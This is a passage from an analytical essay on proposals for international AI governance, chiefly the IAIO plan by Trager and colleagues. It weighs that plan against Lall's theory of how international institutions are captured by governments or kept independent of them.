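| CERN, the European physics laboratory | Bring research on AI capabilities or safety together in one place | It regulates and does no research, so the two could exist side by side |
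| A club of allies | Set standards among countries that trust one another | It aims to include rivals, which makes it more legitimate but slower to set up |

They reject the IAEA model partly because the Security Council is slow and politicised. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the IAEA also verifies only the declarations of states without nuclear weapons, and an AI agency that left out the leading powers would miss most of the risk. Their plan differs less clearly from a club. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary of the plan, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the IAIO and use their trade policies to draw in the rest, but the IAIO would be a club if the rest stayed out.

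### What the evidence shows

Trager and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that such a system can work. The first is that the number of civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Flying became much safer, but these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from auditing governments. Countries signed the convention that created ICAO in December 1944, but ICAO's audit programme began only in January 1999, according to its *USOAP Background and Evolution*. Better aircraft, navigation and training could have reduced accidents in the decades between.

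The second is that the share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. FATF (2022) says this figure refers to laws and regulations, and its findings on results are much worse. Of 120 countries assessed, 97% were rated low or moderate at getting banks and other businesses to prevent money laundering, and only 10% had effective supervision. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach. The Basel Institute on Governance finds that the gap between rules and results is growing in some areas, including the quality of financial supervision.

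This is a serious problem for the AI plan, which relies on national regulators to supervise companies. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO judge results, as FATF does, and acknowledge that FATF's effect on money laundering is hard to measure. But FATF's experience suggests that an auditor can find weak supervision in most countries without getting them to fix it.

The third is a large review of research on treaties, which Trager and colleagues cite as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. Two of the review's researchers, Poirier and Hoffman, summarise it differently in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. They report that treaties governing trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Such treaties differ from a safety agreement with trade penalties attached. In the other fields they studied, enforcement mechanisms such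 as financial sanctions were the only design choice that seemed to help.

The review gives some support to the IAIO's penalties but less to its audits, since it found no benefit from oversight or transparency mechanisms. It also found no measurable effect from maritime treaties, although shipping is one of the plan's models. Agreements negotiated by fewer countries tended to do better, which favours starting with a small group of countries.

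### Objections and the authors' replies

Rival powers have less in common on AI than on aviation or nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers all wanted to stop others from getting the bomb, which made the IAEA easier to run. Governments might treat the IAIO as a chance to learn what their rivals' companies can do. The authors reply that powerful states also share an interest in preventing catastrophes and in keeping dangerous capabilities from smaller actors. They suggest giving the leading AI countries a larger say in running the IAIO, but admit the problem is difficult.

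Technical secrets could leak even if IAIO staff never enter a company, because they need to understand the technology to write good standards. According to the proposal, some standards require little secret knowledge, such as a test of whether a model will explain how to carry out a terrorist attack. Others require more. If a company found a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the IAIO would need to know this to set its threshold properly, but the company's government would want to keep it secret.

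The authors suggest following the IAEA, which persuaded governments to share intelligence by letting only a few staff see it and punishing leaks. A government could also recommend a standard without explaining why. The authors still expect governments to withhold some useful information.

They say less about controlling software at borders, though they expect that export controls will have to evolve and mention techniques for marking digital files and tracing their history. But the import ban would also cover goods, and a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Chips are physical objects that only a few companies make, so the export limits look much easier to enforce than the import limits.

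The authors also accept that the system could break down if an important market left. Under the strong version, the remaining members would have to choose between trading with that market and keeping their own certificates. If several chose to keep trading, the agreement might collapse or be reduced to the weaker version, in which enforcement is voluntary. The authors answer that a similar requirement has worked well in parts of maritime regulation.

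Finally, the trade limits might break the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Those rules allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily. WTO judges may ask how important the goal is, how much the measure contributes to it, how much it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive one is reasonably available. The authors think the limits would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI, and that basing them on an international standard would help. Their legal case therefore depends on evidence that the limits work, which nobody can have before the system exists.

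### What outside critics say

Several critics attack international AI regulation in general, without addressing the IAIO. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds both international governance and the control of computing power "wanting". It instead proposes competing private regulators, which would offer AI developers legal protection and could withdraw it from any who broke the rules.

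Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) review other sceptics in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. Anton Leicht argues that international agreements cannot bind a US government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. If Leicht is right, the IAIO would lack the United States, the member whose market and technology matter most. Researchers at Chatham House, a London think tank, believe that real global coordination will become feasible only after a cross-border AI crisis.

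A third sceptic, Christoph, doubts that strict rules in one market will spread to others, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and provide the extra safety paperwork only where the law demands it. Under the IAIO proposal, however, better paperwork for foreign customers would not help a company whose home country had lost its certificate.

The proposal also faces a technical difficulty, because national regulators would rely on tests of AI models. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote a 2024 warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that such tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. A model might therefore be dangerous even if the IAIO confirmed that a regulator had carried out every required test.

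### The plan's assumptions in late 2026

Trager and colleagues assumed that the leading AI countries would regulate first. They thought national systems combining legal liability with licensing, or something similar, would probably emerge in the coming years. They also wanted a global summit to begin talks that would settle the IAIO's structure within six months. Summits took place in Britain, South Korea and France, and several governments set up institutes to test AI models. But Scholefield and colleagues describe many international efforts as relying on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

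National regulation has developed more slowly than the plan requires. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions as of 30 July 2026 and found that only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the European Union (EU), none of the jurisdictions legally required a developer to evaluate its models, and almost none of the official testing bodies had the power to act on their findings. The sample excludes the United States and China but includes Britain, which Trager and colleagues had counted among the leaders.

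*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) classes the US president's 2025 order and action plan on AI as deregulatory, and the US government's main risk framework is voluntary. California's law on frontier models imposes duties concerning catastrophic risks and serious safety incidents. Neither that law nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to get a licence before they train a model. The EU's binding duties come closest to the substitute for licensing that the authors had in mind.

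Both laws do use computing thresholds, but they are higher than the plan's example. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. The 1,000-chip data centre in the earlier calculation would need almost ten months to reach the EU's threshold and about eight years to reach California's.

The right threshold also keeps changing. Better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with less computing power, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as companies spend more on training, a low threshold covers more models that are far behind the best. Experts also disagree about whether to count the computing power developers use to improve a model after its initial training. Lennart Heim, one of the twelve authors, and Leonie Koessler have since argued that regulators may need to revise thresholds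 as often as every couple of months. An international body would struggle to revise them that often.

Certification is also at an early stage. International networks already help countries to recognise one another's certificates for other products, but *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) notes that these networks still have to be extended to AI. Companies can be certified under an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate confirms that a company has an audited process for managing AI risks, but not that any of its systems is safe, and it covers organisations, not countries.

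An international body that audits countries' AI rules, with trade limits that depend on its findings, is still only a proposal. Existing controls on chip exports most closely resemble the plan's conditional market access. But they serve geopolitical aims as well as safety, so a country denied chips because it is a rival cannot get them by regulating AI well.

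## What the theory implies for the design of international AI bodies

Trager and colleagues cite Lall's book once in the IAIO proposal, in footnote 103, for the view that an independent organisation often needs a permanent secretariat separate from its members, and that such a secretariat appears to help its credibility, legitimacy and effectiveness. Lall was one of the twelve authors, but the proposal does not show who wrote that passage.

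The book supports the claim about effectiveness if "independent" means independent in practice. It also gives some support to the claim about credibility, since Lall reports that Chinese officials thought a new development bank needed autonomy to be credible. But it gives little support to the idea that founders can secure an independent secretariat by writing independence into a charter. In the book's last chapter, *The Politics of Performance*, Lall concludes that attempts to improve institutions by redesigning their formal rules are "unlikely to bear fruit".

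Trager and colleagues rely on formal design, including the board and its voting rules, to stop governments from using the IAIO for political ends outside its mandate, which is close to what Lall calls capture. Lall would expect a powerful government to ignore such rules when it had enough to gain. Neither he nor his co-authors have worked out what his theory means for the IAIO, and the last chapter of his book does not mention AI, so any application of the theory to the IAIO is inference.

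### Seats for the leading AI countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves ten board seats for the countries that the outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues suggest similar seats on an AI body, reassigned as countries' capabilities change, because the leading countries might not join otherwise. They would also give places to other countries, technical experts and civil society. They mention weighted voting and consensus as other ways to give powerful states more influence.

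Lall's autonomy score suggests that reserved seats would do the least harm. The IAIO would lose the full point for avoiding a veto if it used weighted voting or consensus, but it would lose nothing by reserving seats, as long as each seat carried one vote. This advantage could easily disappear in practice, since many institutions that are allowed to decide by majority vote work by consensus anyway.

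A seat also gives a government regular chances to put pressure on the staff, and the countries with reserved seats would have the regulators that most needed a strict audit. Suppose the auditors find that a leading country's regulator approves models without reading the risk assessments. The country's delegate asks for a second review and mentions that next year's contribution is still under discussion. Several other board members' countries buy their chips from that country. The board keeps postponing a decision on the audit, though nobody proposes to reject it.

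The plan's trade penalties would not address a country pressuring the auditors, because they punish only bad regulation. The founders could make interference with an audit a ground for losing the certificate, but somebody would still have to prove the interference and be willing to act on it.

Trager and colleagues also suggest that the governing body could elect the IAIO's staff for limited terms, with regional quotas. This is risky on Lall's theory, because officials who want another term need the votes of the governments they audit. Single terms would reduce the problem, although officials might still hope for a job at home afterwards.

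### Legal form and outside allies

The proposal leaves open whether the IAIO would be a UN agency, a private non-profit organisation or a public–private partnership. The model for a private body is the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages the internet's domain name system. ICANN has done parts of that job well, but critics, including governments that want more influence, complain that it lacks legitimate oversight. The models for a partnership are Gavi and the Global Fund. Lall's book counts both as successes, although Trager and colleagues do not cite him on them.

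Lall's theory gives a reason to favor a partnership, which would put charities, companies and researchers on the board, where they could see a government interfering and object. But Gavi's partners have a stake in it partly because they help to deliver vaccines, and a body that audits regulators has less work to share. Such a body's best candidates for a deep alliance are probably university groups and testing institutes that could design the safety tests in its standards. Lall adds that outsiders can protect an institution without working alongside it, by campaigning for it, spreading information about it or giving it money. AI safety campaign groups could do all three.

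### What the IAIO's staff would know

The other source of autonomy in Lall's theory is work that governments find hard to monitor. The table matches the IAIO's functions to the tasks in his scheme. These matches are inferences, and some are loose.

| Function of the IAIO | Closest task in Lall's scheme | Cost to states of monitoring the staff |
|---|---|---|
| Getting governments to agree on minimum standards | Facilitating agreements | Low |
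| Auditing national regulators | Monitoring compliance | Low |
| Helping countries to set up regulators | Capacity building | Low |
| Writing technical tests and thresholds | Designing interventions | High |
| Monitoring companies for countries that ask for it (optional) | Implementing operations | High |

States could easily monitor the IAIO's central function, auditing, because its information would come from governments. National regulators would act as a "firewall", keeping companies' secrets from international staff. Trager and colleagues accept that this limits how good the IAIO's standards can be.

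Lall's theory suggests that the IAIO's staff would be less independent if they learned about frontier AI only from the leading countries' regulators, because they could not know more than those governments do. They might still know more than the delegates of countries without large AI companies. In that case, the IAIO would be better able to resist those countries' governments than the leading ones, which are more likely to dominate it.

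The proposal contains some partial remedies, although Trager and colleagues offer them for other reasons. If regulators know how much computing power went into a model and how well it scores on standard tests, they can estimate how efficient its algorithms are without seeing them. The IAIO could also keep a register of who owns AI chips and where they are, which would let it check what governments tell it. And by monitoring companies on behalf of smaller countries, its staff would gain first-hand experience, though seldom of the most advanced models. If Lall is right, these optional measures could do more to make the IAIO independent than the make-up of its board.

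The IAEA did persuade governments to share intelligence, but it may have lost some independence in doing so. Governments can brief the director general privately. Allison Carnegie, who also co-wrote the proposal, and Austin Carson note that powerful states make sure they trust whoever gets that job. The IAEA may therefore have gained information partly by giving those states influence over who leads it.

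### AI companies as allies and as regulated firms

AI companies are the most powerful allies the IAIO could find, and they are also the firms it exists to regulate. A company that needs its country's certificate to export might well lobby its government not to interfere with the auditors. But the same company would gain from lenient standards, so it could defend the IAIO's existence while working to weaken each expensive test.

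Lall's earlier research on finance is a better guide to this problem than his book. In a 2012 article he asked why the Basel Committee, which draws up international rules for banks, had twice failed to achieve its own aims. The committee tried to overhaul its rules after the Asian financial crisis of 1997, but regulators abandoned the new rules before fully applying them. The committee's next set of rules, Basel III, also fell far short of its aims. Lall attributed both failures to the timing and sequence of rule-making.

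In 2015 he developed the argument further and also applied it to the International Accounting Standards Board. Financial rules are so technical that only some groups can act first. Those groups set the agenda, and their proposals become harder to change at each later stage.

AI standards are likely to work similarly. Companies know which tests are practical and can send experts to the first meeting. If a company proposes a method for measuring dangerous capabilities, and the IAIO builds its licensing rules around it, a consumer group that finds a flaw two years later will have to ask every regulator to start again.

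Lall's book finds that technical complexity protects international staff from governments, while his finance articles find that it gives power to whoever has the expertise early on. These findings are compatible when the staff are themselves the experts, as they often are in an aid agency. But many of the leading experts in AI work for AI companies, so technical complexity could free the IAIO from governments and make it dependent on industry. Lall's measure of autonomy would even count a large donation from one of these companies as a source of independence.

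Trager and colleagues are aware of industry capture, and they praise the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, for dividing its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power. Yet they suggest that a private or public–private body could update its rules quickly, citing the International Accounting Standards Board as one example. Lall's work on timing implies that equal votes at the end of rule-making would not be enough. The IAIO would also need its own technical staff, and independent experts would have to take part before anyone wrote the first draft.

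### A small secretariat for the AI summits

Lall has also contributed to advice on the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), thirty authors in all, published *The Future of the AI Summit Series* in January 2025. They compared three ways to run the summits:

- **Light coordination.** The host country does most of the work, as in the G7. This is cheap and flexible, but records and experience get lost between summits.
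- **A hybrid.** A small core team stays on from one summit to the next, while each host keeps much of its freedom.
- **A formal secretariat.** Permanent, independent staff provide the most continuity and can help to limit the influence of powerful participants. It costs more, takes longer to negotiate and may give influence to whichever organisation houses it.

They recommended the hybrid, which could grow over time without becoming a "full-blown bureaucracy". They worried that too much structure would weaken the political commitment that had made the summits work.

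This is in tension with Lall's book, where he suggests that the G20's lack of a permanent secretariat could decisively limit its ability to solve problems. He also quotes a complaint that each host uses the agenda for its own national causes. Velasco and colleagues see the same pattern in the AI summits, whose focus has largely followed the host's priorities. They would have a committee of leading AI countries set the agenda on advanced AI, whereas Lall's theory favours giving that job to the staff.

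The memo states that authorship does not imply agreement with every recommendation, so it does not show that Lall changed his mind. The two positions are also partly compatible, because the summits have no standing organisation that could be independent, and a small team might be the most that governments would accept. But Lall's theory holds that states are most public-spirited before an institution exists. If that is right, a stronger secretariat would be harder to negotiate later, because governments would know better what they stood to lose from it.

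In July 2026 Lall and thirteen co-authors published a follow-up (Velasco, Schuler et al. 2026). They found that the summits had grown and had hosts through 2028, but still relied on an ad hoc secretariat and on agendas set by the hosts. They again called for a more durable secretariat. This brings the update a little closer to the book's position, though the secretariat would have only a small part of the independence that Lall's theory recommends.

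Lall's only sole-authored paper on AI concerns a different subject. In *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*, Lall (2026) finds that Western Europeans in occupations more exposed to AI tend to support redistribution less. The only AI talk the University of Oxford lists for him, from May 2025, was on the same topic.

### A joint AI laboratory for mid-sized powers

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and 27 colleagues, including Lall, propose a different kind of institution, in which countries other than the United States and China would pool computing power, researchers and data to build frontier models together. They argue that these countries must otherwise either depend on foreign AI or fall behind. An example of the danger of dependence came in 2026, when American export controls forced the AI company Anthropic to suspend access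 to its newest models for a time, according to the Oxford Martin School.

The partnership would have fewer core research sites than members, and participants would share costs and licences. Member states would oversee it, while appointed leaders would have "operational autonomy". Abecassis and colleagues want to avoid the slow consensus procedures that have held back some earlier joint projects. Their design is close to Lall's view of what works, but they leave open who would appoint the leaders and what would stop a government from pressuring them.

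Lall's model of capture applies quite directly to the laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028. Suppose ten members each valued guaranteed access to the resulting model at $1 billion. Together they would gain $10 billion, so the project would be worth founding. Once the money was in a common fund, however, each government would compare its $1 billion benefit with the value of steering a data centre or a research contract to its own territory. There would be fewer core sites than members, so some governments would not get one.

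The laboratory has one advantage over the IAIO, because Lall would expect its work to give the staff more freedom. They would run experiments and decide how to use scarce computing power, and delegates would find it hard to tell a bad research decision from a bold one. That difficulty would also make it harder for members to notice when the staff were wasting money.

### From aid agencies to a security regulator

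Lall tested his theory on institutions that aid donors had rated, which included none of the institutions on which the IAIO is modeled. Several parts of the theory seem to apply differently to national security.

Lall's account of public-spirited founders depends partly on governments not foreseeing how each will fare. The leading AI countries already know they lead, so governments might begin bargaining for national advantage during the negotiations, which could leave the IAIO weak from the start.

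Governments would also try harder to see what the staff were doing, because an office that held secrets about frontier AI would be a more obvious target for spies than one that delivered food aid. Charities and journalists would be less effective as allies, since they cannot easily defend a decision if the evidence for it is secret. And a government that is willing to stop its companies from selling to foreign customers on security grounds may not yield when those companies ask it not to interfere with the IAIO.

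In Lall's theory, good results also protect an institution, but an AI safety regulator would find them harder to demonstrate than an aid agency, which can show donors how many people it has fed. If the regulator prevents a disaster, it may have nothing to show, and governments may conclude that it was never needed.

These differences do not make capture less likely. If anything, the temptation is greater where more is at stake, so Lall's diagnosis may apply to AI better than his remedies do. He writes that the severity of the problem should vary between fields, depending on how well members can enforce the rules, how uncertain they are about future threats to their interests and how hard it is to renegotiate, but he leaves that variation for further research.

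### Whether an AI body should be autonomous

Lall wants governments to treat international institutions more like central banks. He also suggests that international staff seek weaker oversight bodies and the right to vet items that states want on the agenda. These requests are modest coming from an agency that distributes food, but governments would have better reasons to refuse them to a body that could close foreign markets to a country's AI products. A parliament can change the mandate of a central bank that goes badly wrong, but no parliament could change the IAIO's.

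Lall's answer to such worries is to hold institutions accountable through evaluations, public records and complaints. All of these are harder to provide when publishing the evidence for an audit could reveal how a company trains its models. A country that disputed a decision might need to appeal to a small panel with access to secret files, and the public would have to trust the panel.

The case for independence is probably strongest for the audits. Whether a regulator applies its own rules is largely a question of fact, and the country under audit has an interest in the answer. But setting the standards means weighing safety against cost and access to the technology, and governments have a better claim than officials to make that choice. Lall's concept of policy autonomy covers both tasks, since it includes the power to decide what an institution should do.

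### International AI bodies in 2026

The UN held the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in 2026. All 193 member states were invited, with a first report from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to inform them, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). On Lall's theory, the dialogue has little prospect of independence, because governments can easily control the work of helping them talk. The panel has expertise that most delegates lack, and it offers governments less to capture because it gives out neither money nor certificates. The main risk is that its experts come to speak for their governments, as the experts on the World Health Organization's board did.

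The International Network of AI Safety Institutes brings together official bodies that test AI models. Velasco and colleagues reported that in January 2025 it included institutes from nine countries and the European AI Office, but not China. They warned that China might feel excluded if the summits relied heavily on the network. The institutes work for their own governments, so the network is not independent of states in Lall's sense. It could still be a valuable partner for a body like the IAIO, which would need people who know how to test models.

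China announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. China's delegation leader did not mention it in his remarks at the Delhi summit the following year, according to *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* by the research institute IAPS. Lall's book discusses a relevant comparison, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China effectively leads. He cites research finding that the bank had considerable autonomy in its early years despite China's veto, and he suggests that international scrutiny gave China a reason to hold back. He therefore sees no reason to assume that an institution will perform worse because an authoritarian state leads it.

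He is less sure that such autonomy will last. China has fewer independent civil society groups than the United States, and it may distrust foreign partners that could help the bank's staff resist pressure. The same concern would apply to WAICO. The bank at least has some protection because delegates struggle to judge its complicated infrastructure loans. An organisation that mainly promoted cooperation would not have that protection.
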